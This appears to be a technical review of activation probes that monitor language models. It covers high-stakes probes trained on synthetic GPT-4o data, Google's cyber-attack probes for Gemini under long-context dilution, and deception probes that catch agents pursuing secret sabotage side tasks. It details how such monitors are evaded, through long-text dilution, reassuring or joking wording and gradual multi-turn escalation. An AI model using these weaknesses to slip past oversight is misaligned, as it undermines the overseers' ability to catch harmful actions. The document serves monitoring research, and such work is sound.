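Training the probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages gives θ = c + f, with a threshold halfway between the two classes, at (|c|² + |f|²)/2. If f is longer than c, the rewritten chat messages score above the threshold and the dialogue lines below it, so the probe gets both wrong. Devbunova found this pattern. Training on equal numbers from all four sets gives θ = c, because both class averages contain half of f, which cancels. Devbunova used logistic regression, which works somewhat differently, but the same reasoning applies approximately.

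The lengths of c and f matter only when format and label are correlated in training. Li and Kim created such a correlation by training on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, the reverse of the usual relationship. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. On this account, the drop was small because grammaticality changes the activations much more than probability does, whereas Devbunova's probe failed because layout changed them more than purpose did.

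Examples that look similar but belong to the opposite class serve the same purpose as Devbunova's rewritten chat messages. Balani and Panda's English probe trained on XSTest's alarming but harmless requests and reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new ones. In contrast, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29–42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in an independent set. Balani and Panda also cite an experiment by Schwarz in which a probe's AUROC fell from over 0.99 to 0.59–0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form.

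The pairing makes the high-stakes training data resemble Devbunova's four-set design for tone, language, length and style. Alarming vocabulary still occurs mainly in one class, so in that respect the data are closer to the usual design. The corresponding fix would be to add trivial messages with alarming words and serious messages with mild ones. The probe should then rely less on those words, though Devbunova's results don't show that this would extend to wordings the new messages leave out.

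## Tests on existing datasets and hand-written prompts

GPT-4o wrote every message in the transfer experiment, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising how GPT-4o writes about serious problems. McKenzie and colleagues also tested their probes on six existing datasets and on about 100 prompts they wrote themselves. GPT-4o still labelled the six datasets, but the texts come from other sources, including doctors, social media users and people trying to provoke a chatbot.

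### The six datasets

The table gives each dataset's average text length and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its vocabulary and that of the training data. McKenzie and colleagues state the AUROC for only two datasets and show the rest in a chart. The average over all six is about 0.916, so the other four must average about 0.91.

| Dataset | Content | Test texts | Average tokens | Divergence | AUROC |
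|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test split | Single messages by GPT-4o | Not stated | 99 | 0.02 | Above 0.99 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, often about harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which an assistant uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 2.11 | In chart only |
| MT Samples | Doctors' medical reports | 604 | 785 | 1.76 | In chart only |
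| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 2.50 | In chart only |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 1.81 | In chart only |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, in several languages | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

ToolACE is synthetic. McKenzie and colleagues mark it as such in their list of datasets, but they describe all the data as human-generated in the list's caption and call all six datasets real-world in their online summary. Testing on ToolACE can show how the probe handles a different kind of synthetic text, but not how it handles text written by people.

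For each dataset, the researchers drew a random sample of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts, and GPT-4o rated them with the same prompt as the synthetic messages. The researchers again dropped texts with middling stakes scores, then kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. (The paper gives the minimum confidence score for these datasets as 6 in one place and 8 in another.)

Four of the datasets also have a development split, a separate set of texts for making design decisions. McKenzie and colleagues used these splits to choose the attention probe as their main probe and to choose prompts for the language models they compared it with. A design that suits a dataset's development split will probably also suit its test split, even though the texts are different. Mental Health and Aya have no development split, so they are cleaner tests of generalisation.

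### A fall from 0.99 to 0.916

The probes rank fewer than one pair in 100 the wrong way round on the synthetic test messages, but about one in 12 on the existing datasets. If the scores in each class again follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy falls from about 95% to about 84%. Changing the source of the text therefore reduces the probes' performance much more than changing the language, length, tone or style within the synthetic data, which had no effect that McKenzie and colleagues considered significant.

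The probe's simplicity is probably not the main reason. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on the same synthetic messages, adjusting billions of weights instead of a few thousand. Of the two medium-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better than the probes on the existing datasets and Gemma-3-12B did worse.

Checkervarty provides more direct evidence that the synthetic data are the problem. The study trained probes on Gemma-3-27B activations from four of the six datasets (all except Mental Health and Aya). Probes trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another part of it reached an average AUROC of 0.981, so the activations contain enough information to predict GPT-4o's labels almost perfectly. But these probes can also learn shortcuts specific to each dataset, such as the name of a serious disease that recurs in the medical reports, so it may be impossible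 for a probe trained on synthetic data to reach 0.981.

Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge the stakes works better than the probe, by either 1.3 or 5.4 points of average AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues report an average of 0.929 for this baseline in one appendix and 0.970 in another, and they don't explain the difference.

### What 43% means for a monitor

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe catches 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model catches 55%. If a company monitored 10,000 conversations, of which 100 were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms among the other 9,900, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. About 36% of the language model's flags would be correct.

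The share of correct flags (the precision) depends heavily on how common high-stakes conversations are:

| Share of conversations that are high-stakes | High-stakes cases in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 430 | 90 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 4% |

These estimates are probably optimistic, because the test sets contain no texts with middling stakes, and a monitor would flag some of those too. The 43% figure also appears to be an average over the datasets. McKenzie and colleagues describe the rate as low on every dataset except the medical reports, so the probe probably catches fewer than 43% on most of the others.

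The estimates for the smaller datasets are also imprecise. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes test conversations, so a 1% limit allows no false positives. A single low-stakes conversation with an unusually high score would set the threshold for the whole dataset.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe shouldn't act alone if false alarms affect users directly. They suggest using it as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20–40% and passing whatever it flags to a stronger, more expensive monitor. At 20%, the filter would pass on 1,980 of the 9,900 low-stakes conversations, so the stronger monitor would process only about a fifth of the traffic.

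Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.916 implies that the filter would catch about 87% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 20%, and about 96% at 40%. These figures are rough, because at a false positive rate of 1% the same assumption gives 35%, while the measured figure is 43%.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested combining the two monitors. They sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores, those closest to the median, to a language model and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did no better when it processed every conversation than when it processed only the most uncertain 40%.

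This rule works because half of the test conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary low-stakes one, and the rule would send the language model the wrong cases. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend it for a deployed system.

### Why the drop has no single explanation

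Each dataset differs from the synthetic messages in many ways at once, so a probe's results on the medical reports don't isolate the effect of length. The same is true of language in Aya and tone in the social media posts. A report in MT Samples is about eight times as long as the average synthetic message, but it is also a document instead of a message to a chatbot, uses specialist vocabulary and always concerns medicine. If a probe does badly on it, any of these differences could be responsible.

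The format also differs from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that each Anthropic HH-RLHF example starts with a standard system prompt (general instructions to the assistant) and then alternates between user and assistant. Every synthetic training example is a single user message, so the probe has to score assistant text without having been trained on any.

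Even the divergence figures combine the effects of several changes. Suppose English made up 61% of the training tokens, as it does of the messages, and the languages shared no tokens. An English dataset with exactly the same English vocabulary would then have a divergence of ln(1/0.61), or about 0.5, just because it contains no Hindi, German or French. The divergence of 1.77 for Anthropic HH-RLHF, which is in English, therefore reflects the missing languages as well as different vocabulary.

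The two published scores also don't follow the size of the shift. The probe does worse on Aya than on Anthropic HH-RLHF, even though Aya has a much lower divergence and its prompts are about as long as the shortest training messages. Comparing more datasets of this kind wouldn't help much, because six datasets can't separate the effects of length, language, tone, topic, format and label difficulty.

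Training settings can also affect scores on outside datasets. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on the synthetic data, combining either 4 or 128 batches of messages in each update of its weights. The AUROC on ToolACE was around 0.9 with 4 batches and below 0.7 with 128. The training messages were the same, so a low score on an outside dataset can be partly due to the training settings rather than the data.

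Measuring the effect of one property requires changing it while keeping the rest of the text the same. Wiryadi did this for language by translating these datasets into Indonesian, and the AUROC fell by only about one point. McKenzie and colleagues report no similar experiment for length or tone, such as asking people to rewrite the same medical question in both a calm and a frantic tone.

### How far people agree with the labels

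To check GPT-4o's labels, McKenzie and colleagues rated only 20 texts from each dataset themselves. Overall agreement was 86.7% with GPT-4o and 77.6% between reviewers, and the table shows both rates by dataset.

| Dataset | Reviewers agree with GPT-4o | Reviewers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| MT Samples | 93% | 85% |
| Mental Health | 92% | 85% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 89% | 80% |
| ToolACE | 87% | 79% |
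| MTS Dialog | 84% | 78% |
| Aya Redteaming | 75% | 58% |

The margins of error are wide because there are so few texts. For Aya, they are ±13 points for agreement with GPT-4o and ±21 points for agreement between reviewers. The order of the other five datasets could easily be due to chance.

The reviewers also saw only texts that GPT-4o had rated as clearly high-stakes or clearly low-stakes, because the rest had been filtered out. People would probably agree with GPT-4o less often on unfiltered conversations. On the other hand, the reviewers could use the whole scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers split their scores at 5, so a reviewer who found a text borderline could end up on the opposite side from GPT-4o by a single point.

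Wrong labels put a limit on how well any probe can score. Suppose that a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, in a way that nothing in the text predicts. A probe whose AUROC would be A with correct labels then has a measured AUROC of

A(1 − 2e) + e.

With 5% of the labels wrong, even a perfect probe would score only 0.95.

Checkervarty's probes reached 0.981 on four of the datasets, so by this formula no more than about 2% of those labels can be wrong at random. Random label errors therefore can't explain most of the fall to 0.916. On Aya, reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o in 25% of cases. Those can't all be random mistakes by GPT-4o, because no probe could then score above 0.75, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe scores 0.90.

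The Aya result has two possible explanations. The reviewers may have misjudged many of the prompts, which is plausible because they often disagreed with each other. Or GPT-4o may differ from the reviewers in a consistent way that the probe learned from its training labels. In that case, the score of 0.90 would partly measure how well the probe imitates GPT-4o, and it would fall if people supplied the labels.

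### Language outside the synthetic data

Aya is the only multilingual dataset of the six. Each of its prompts is a single message, similar in length to the shortest synthetic messages. Aya is therefore the best of the six for testing whether the probe works on real text in other languages. The probe's AUROC on it is 0.90, well above chance.

The score combines all the languages, however, and could hide a complete failure in one of them. Suppose the probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on nine tenths of the prompts, and the rest were in a language where its scores were noise, centred halfway between the usual high-stakes and low-stakes averages. Its overall AUROC would still be about 0.90 on the bell-curve assumption. McKenzie and colleagues don't break the result down by language, so we can't tell whether the probe does equally well in every language.

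Aya tests cultural knowledge as well as language. One prompt asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre. A probe that handles the language well could still give this request a low score if the model doesn't connect the word "sati" with the practice. McKenzie and colleagues give such cultural references as one reason reviewers found the dataset hard to label.

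The probe did surprisingly well against other monitors on Aya, clearly beating every language model except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that different language models classify ambiguous cases differently, since the two successful monitors both rely on Llama-3.3-70B. If so, the probe may have done well partly because Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o distinguish high stakes from low stakes in similar ways.

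### Tone outside the synthetic data

The Mental Health posts are the closest of the six to a test of tone, because people describe distress in their own words. The probes did badly on these posts. Almost every language model in the comparison beat them, though the softmax probe outperformed a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why.

Some of the errors are false alarms on very short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" These errors could come from length rather than tone, because even the shortest type of synthetic message has about 20 words, so the probe's training data included no three-word remarks. GPT-4o also had little information when it labelled such remarks, since a question about a schedule could refer to surgery or to a film.

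The longer posts are more relevant to tone. The probes made mistakes on accounts of depression that include sentences about coping or minor details, or that put grave statements beside polite or hopeful ones. In the published example, the writer mentions suicidal thoughts, describes a way of venting and thanks the readers.

McKenzie and colleagues list these mistakes as false positives, which would mean that the probe flagged posts GPT-4o had rated as low-stakes. If that is correct, the friendly tone may have misled GPT-4o, and many people would agree with the probe on the published example. If "false positives" was meant to be "false negatives", the friendly tone caused the probe to miss a serious case. Because either reading is possible, the example is weak evidence about whether the probe is too sensitive to tone.

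The transfer experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because GPT-4o wrote each message in a single tone. When a post moves from despair to gratitude within a few lines, its score depends on how much weight the probe gives each part.

### Calibration

A probe is well calibrated if its outputs match the share of texts that are high-stakes, so that about 30% of texts with an output of about 0.3 are high-stakes, for example. McKenzie and colleagues found that the share was usually higher than the output, so the probes tend to underestimate stakes relative to GPT-4o. With a threshold of 0.5, they would miss more high-stakes texts than a well-calibrated probe would.

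Calibration was worst on Mental Health and MTS Dialog. The MTS Dialog result may be due to chance, because the dataset has only 86 conversations, which leaves few in each range of probe output. McKenzie and colleagues interpret the poor calibration and low AUROC on Mental Health as a sign that the probes did not reliably learn what counts as high-stakes in these posts.

AUROC doesn't reveal this kind of error. A company could correct it by setting a separate threshold for each type of conversation, but would need labelled examples of each type.

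In real traffic, the outputs would instead be too high. Half of the training messages and half of the test texts are high-stakes, so even a perfectly calibrated output of 0.9 is correct only when high-stakes and low-stakes cases are equally common. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes and the two classes otherwise looked the same as before, the odds of 9 to 1 would be multiplied by 1/99, giving a probability of about 8%.

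### Adding examples from the new setting

A company can improve the probe by labelling some of its own conversations. McKenzie and colleagues simulated this with the four datasets that have development splits. They trained a probe on the synthetic data, then trained it for 20 more epochs on a small sample, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, from a development split.

According to the online summary, 32 such examples raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. With 256 examples, the probe scored higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

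In the paper, McKenzie and colleagues report that the attention probe, trained on synthetic data alone, averaged more than 0.95 on the development splits of the same datasets. They don't explain why the adaptation experiment starts so much lower, so the improvement within that experiment is more trustworthy than the exact levels.

The synthetic messages remain useful after this step. A probe trained only on the new examples did much worse with small samples and slightly worse even with 256 examples. Mixing the new examples into the synthetic data from the start, with each one repeated five times, worked no better than adding them afterwards.

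Thirty-two examples may be hard to find, because half of them have to be high-stakes. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, a company would have to label about 1,600 to find 16, and about 12,800 for the larger sample. GPT-4o can label them quickly, but the company would then be adapting the probe to GPT-4o's judgement again.

A less balanced sample might work too. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from training probes on very few positive examples and many negative ones. One of its tasks was detecting spam, a much simpler concept than stakes, so the method may not work as well here.

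Adapting a probe to one setting also may not help much in another. Checkervarty trained probes on real texts from one of the four datasets and tested them on the other three. The median AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.98 for the same test on synthetic conversations written to imitate the four datasets. The imitations evidently resemble one another more than the real texts do, so tests on synthetic conversations overstate how well a probe will transfer between real datasets.

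More synthetic data of the same kind would probably not close the gap. In Checkervarty's study, the models that generated the training data received a description of each kind of conversation in the test data, and the probes did not improve noticeably after 110 to 170 examples. McKenzie and colleagues already had about 8,000 examples.

### Prompts written to mislead the probe

The hand-written prompts were meant to be difficult. In one, a user has collected a food delivery through an emergency exit and asks whether this was very wrong. The attention probe classified the message as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

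This small test can show what caused a false alarm, which the six datasets can't. Only one word changed, so that word must have caused it. An emergency exit hardly makes a food delivery high-stakes, even if it arguably makes the situation slightly more serious than an ordinary exit would.

Other prompts led the probe to underestimate the stakes of serious requests. Its scores sometimes fell when a prompt contained jokes, when a request for help with something illegal used ethical-sounding words, or when a harmful request followed a harmless one in the same message. The researchers describe these as qualitative findings and give no error rates.

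In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) found that high-stakes probes gave false alarms on legal wording and missed serious cases described in a flat, procedural tone.

An attention probe can give a serious request a low score when the request includes reassuring words. One of the probe's vectors scores the stakes of each word, and the other sets how much each score counts towards the average. McKenzie and colleagues plotted both vectors' outputs for every word in one example. The name of a suspicious device had a high stakes score, but the words about a research purpose had low scores and more weight, so the weighted average came out low.

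To find out how common this is, an experimenter could write each serious request in a plain version, a joking version and a version that states a reassuring purpose. People would have to check that the stakes stayed the same, because a stated purpose can change them.

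## Long and multi-turn inputs: how pooling behaves and what Google found with Gemini

An attention probe can miss a serious request when reassuring words nearby carry more weight. In a long text, thousands of neutral words can have the same effect, even if the probe scores each one correctly. Kramár and colleagues found this problem when testing probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, thousands of times the length of the longest messages in the synthetic data.

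### When correct token scores add up to a wrong answer

The scores in these examples are invented. A text contains ten tokens about a gas leak, each scoring 4, and every other token scores −1. The probe classifies the text as high-stakes if the pooled score is above 0.

A mean probe averages its token scores, so it can miss a leak in a long text. If ten tokens score 4 each and the rest score −1, a 20-token text averages (10 × 4 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 1.5, and the probe correctly detects the leak. A 200-token text with the same ten tokens averages (10 × 4 − 190 × 1) / 200 = −0.75, and the probe misses it. The average is negative for any text longer than 50 tokens.

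A maximum probe gives both texts a score of 4, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on harmless text as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% at 50 tokens and 55% at 800. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain texts. For example, a text about fire drills may cause many and a recipe none, so the rate would probably grow more slowly with length.

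Suppose an attention probe gives the ten relevant tokens an attention score of 3 and the rest a score of 0. In an input of n tokens, the relevant tokens then get 10e³ / (10e³ + n − 10) of the weight, which is 95% at 20 tokens, 51% at 200 and 2% at 10,000.

| Length in tokens | Mean score | Attention weight on the ten tokens | Attention probe's score | Maximum: chance of a false alarm on harmless text |
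|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | 95% | 3.76 | 2% |
| 200 | −0.75 | 51% | 1.57 | 18% |
| 800 | −0.94 | 20% | 0.01 | 55% |
| 10,000 | −1.00 | 2% | −0.90 | Almost 100% |

The attention probe works on longer texts than the mean probe does, but it fails just above 800 tokens. In a text of n tokens, the attention score of the relevant tokens has to exceed ln((n − 10)/40) to keep the pooled score positive. This threshold is about 3 at 810 tokens and 10 at 900,000. Training only on short texts does little to push the probe towards such a large margin.

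At the temperature of 5 that McKenzie and colleagues used, the softmax probe is much closer to the mean. In this example, it fails on inputs of about 120 tokens or more.

Rolling windows avoid both problems in this example. If the ten relevant tokens are adjacent, the best 40-token window averages (40 − 30)/40 = 0.25, however long the rest of the text is. One stray token scoring 4 in a harmless text raises its window's average only to −0.875. But if the ten tokens are scattered over several pages, no window contains enough of them.

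Lowering the threshold for long texts would help the mean probe only up to a point. In a text of n tokens, the ten tokens raise the mean by 50/n above that of a harmless text. If each token score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise in the mean is 2/√n, which shrinks more slowly as n grows. On these assumptions, the AUROC is almost 1 at 20 tokens, 0.89 at 200 and 0.57 at 10,000. An AUROC of 0.57 is close to chance, so no threshold would work at that length.

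All of this assumes that the relevant part stays the same size while the text grows. If half the tokens are relevant instead, the mean score is 1.5 at any length. Evidence about stakes may often grow with the text in this way. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the mean, softmax and attention probes did best on their external datasets because judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation. The two maximum-based rules came close only on MTS Dialog, where a few specific words may be enough to judge the stakes.

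### Google's task and data

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Google has since used their findings in probes that monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

The training set was small and almost entirely made up of short inputs: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 samples of harmless traffic and 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks. An attack counted as short if it was under 10,000 tokens, so even these can be far longer than the synthetic high-stakes messages.

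The researchers made the long test prompts by surrounding a short request with source code. They put each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last code repository. The harmless prompts combined an ordinary coding request with repositories on a related subject, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Many of the harmful requests had also appeared in the short training data, so the researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks, leaving 436. Most of the published error rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the final test used about 231 of those 436. The short and long tests use different requests, so the difference in their results isn't due purely to length, but it is far too large for the choice of requests to be a likely explanation.

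The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then chose a threshold using short validation prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

### Which designs held

The table shows error rates for nine classifiers. The last column is a weighted average over all nine of the study's test sets, including several unrelated to length.

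| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Maximum in training and in use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
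| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean and attention probes work on short prompts and miss nearly every long attack. Dilution would produce exactly this pattern. (In one passage, Kramár and colleagues say that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks.)

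The fourth row supports that explanation. Those probes were trained the same way as the attention probes, but in use they took the highest-scoring token for each attention head. They no longer missed any attacks, so the harmful requests were still producing high token scores somewhere in the text. But they raised false alarms on 44% of the harmless prompts. For a simple maximum over 900,000 independent tokens, one false alarm per 1.6 million tokens would be enough to reach that rate.

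The moving-average probe has a similar fault. It is trained with an ordinary mean, but at inference it keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and its score is the highest value that average reaches. After a run of tokens scoring −1, one stray token scoring 4 lifts the running average to 1.5, while an ordinary mean over the last ten tokens would rise only to −0.5.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study from Anthropic, averages the probe's scores over a sliding window during training as well, and gives more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. Its probes monitor a model's output as the model writes it, so they need a score at every point in the text. A running average suits this because the system has to store only one number between tokens.

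Kramár and colleagues chose a design for further experiments that applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks (about seven of 231) and raised few false alarms. A relevant token shares attention with only the nine others in its window, so the surrounding code can't dilute it.

These figures, including the 3% miss rate, depend on the threshold, which trades missed attacks against false alarms. When the researchers also tried counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, the rolling-window probe missed 10.0% of the long attacks, the design from the automated search missed 30.3%, and the plain attention probe missed 92.2%. The new designs are still far better on long prompts.

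### Longer training data or a better design

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, so the design can handle them. But the activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the researchers had to build a pipeline to load them in parts, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The rolling-window probe achieved nearly the same overall error without training on long prompts. So did the design found with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. The one in the table combines the highest and lowest values from anywhere in the text.

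None of the best designs is clearly ahead of the others, either in overall error or across repeated training runs. The automated search used only short training data, but the score that guided it included errors on long prompts, so we can't conclude that someone with no long data would have found the same design.

A design that works better on long texts won't necessarily work better elsewhere. When Kramár and colleagues tried the same designs with a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found rolling means weaker than attention on most of their datasets, although their version didn't use attention inside the windows.

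The Gemini team sent about 8% of prompts, those with middling probe scores, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is limited help against dilution, because a diluted attack may have such a low probe score that the system would accept it as harmless without sending it to the language model.

### Dilution or length itself

The Gemini prompts become longer and more diluted at the same time. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects for guardrails, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. In some tests, they surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text. In others, they repeated the unsafe passage to fill the same length, so nothing diluted it.

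| Test text | Unsafe texts caught at about 250 words | Unsafe texts caught at about 32,000 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage among harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Averaged over several guardrails, about a third of the loss comes with length alone, and dilution accounts for most of the rest. Accuracy on safe texts hardly changed on average. Guardrails read the text itself and have far more capacity than a probe, so these percentages don't apply to probes. But the results show that dilution isn't limited to simple pooling formulas.

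Chen and colleagues also measured how much attention the token that decides the verdict gives to the unsafe passage in six of the guardrails. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text became 128 times as long. For the attention probe in the invented example, the drop would be more than 70-fold over the same range. A language model is evidently much better than one fixed vector at finding a short passage in a long text.

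Attention pooling doesn't always beat mean pooling on longer texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one language model and applied them to another. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless replies, an attention probe came closest to matching a mean probe on short replies and did substantially worse on long ones. Balancing the classes and penalising large weights narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The study converted activations into a form that can be compared across models, so the result may not hold for a probe used on the same model it was trained on.

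### Conversations that change direction

Multi-turn conversations posed a different problem for the Gemini probes. The test attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become malicious over several turns. The harmless test conversations follow a similar pattern but never become malicious.

The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, about three times its miss rate on short ones. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29%. The two probes that missed the fewest attacks, at 3% and 5%, flagged 70% and 75% of the harmless conversations. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

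Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and more of them might have helped. The false positive rates are rough estimates, because the published figures are consistent with a test set of 61 harmless conversations. The rolling-window probe's rate of 11.5% would then be seven conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't fully solve this shift.

One possible reason is that the token scores themselves can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They found it with yes/no questions, then replayed prewritten conversations to the model and asked the questions again at each stage.

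In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the direction still worked for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. But for questions about the conversation's topic it reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The same thing happened in a role-play in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

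As a precaution, the researchers had already included training conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the assistant gives reversed answers, so the direction had to work whether or not the model was answering truthfully. The direction still reversed in the later conversations.

If a direction for stakes behaved this way, a probe could give a low score to a user who describes a real overdose after twenty messages about a medical drama. No pooling rule could correct that, since every rule starts from the same token scores. However, Lampinen and colleagues chose unusual conversations and tested factuality and ethics, not stakes, so the direction for stakes may be more stable. We can't tell from the high-stakes training data, because every message in it stands alone.

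### How far the Gemini results apply to high-stakes probes

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | High-stakes probes | Gemini probes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Serious consequences if the model makes a mistake | Requests for help with cyber-attacks |
| Language model | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Training data | About 8,000 single messages that GPT-4o wrote and labelled | 3,175 prompts, with short attacks that experts curated and labelled |
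| Attention probe | Reads the activations directly | Passes each activation through a small neural network first |
| Longest test data | Two external datasets averaging about 800 tokens | Prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens |
| What makes a text longer | More words, usually about the same situation | Source code around a short request |

The last row probably matters most. GPT-4o could spend all of a 200-word message on the polluted beach, so the relevant share of a message need not shrink as the message grows. The synthetic length test therefore resembles the repeated passages in *LongGuard* more than the diluted ones, and a probe could pass it with no resistance to dilution.

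The synthetic data also covers a narrow range of lengths, from 20 to 200 words, or roughly 30 to 280 tokens. The longest Gemini prompts are more than 3,000 times as long as the upper end. Even if the relevant part stayed at ten tokens, the attention probe in the invented example would score 1.1 at 280 tokens, and would pass every test in the synthetic range but fail at 10,000 tokens.

The length test therefore shows that the probe works on messages up to the length of a long paragraph, but it provides almost no evidence about how the probe would perform on the transcript of an AI agent that has spent hours editing files. Such a transcript may contain one command that deletes a company's backups, surrounded by thousands of lines of program output. A mean or attention probe trained on short messages could score that command correctly and still classify the transcript as low-stakes. The Gemini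 results make this failure plausible for high-stakes probes, though we can't infer from them at what length it would begin.

### Asking a question instead of pooling the transcript

A more recent method avoids pooling over the whole transcript. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 labelled transcripts to detect false statements that a language model believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents doing long computer tasks. Some agents also had secret instructions to complete a second task that the user hadn't asked for.

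After each step, the researchers insert a short question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and the score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. The probe reads only the tokens of this exchange, so it reads the same number however long the transcript becomes. It relies on the language model's attention to bring relevant evidence forward from earlier steps.

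The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large language model. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse.

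These probes detect deception, so they could miss an agent that deletes the backups by honest mistake. A question about consequences might make them detect high stakes, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test one. The language model also has to process a new question after every step, which takes computation that an ordinary probe doesn't need.

Even this method had problems with long tasks. On BashArena's long episodes, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. Someone monitoring an ordinary agent may not know what to ask about. Scoring every step also brings back the problem with taking the maximum. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one.
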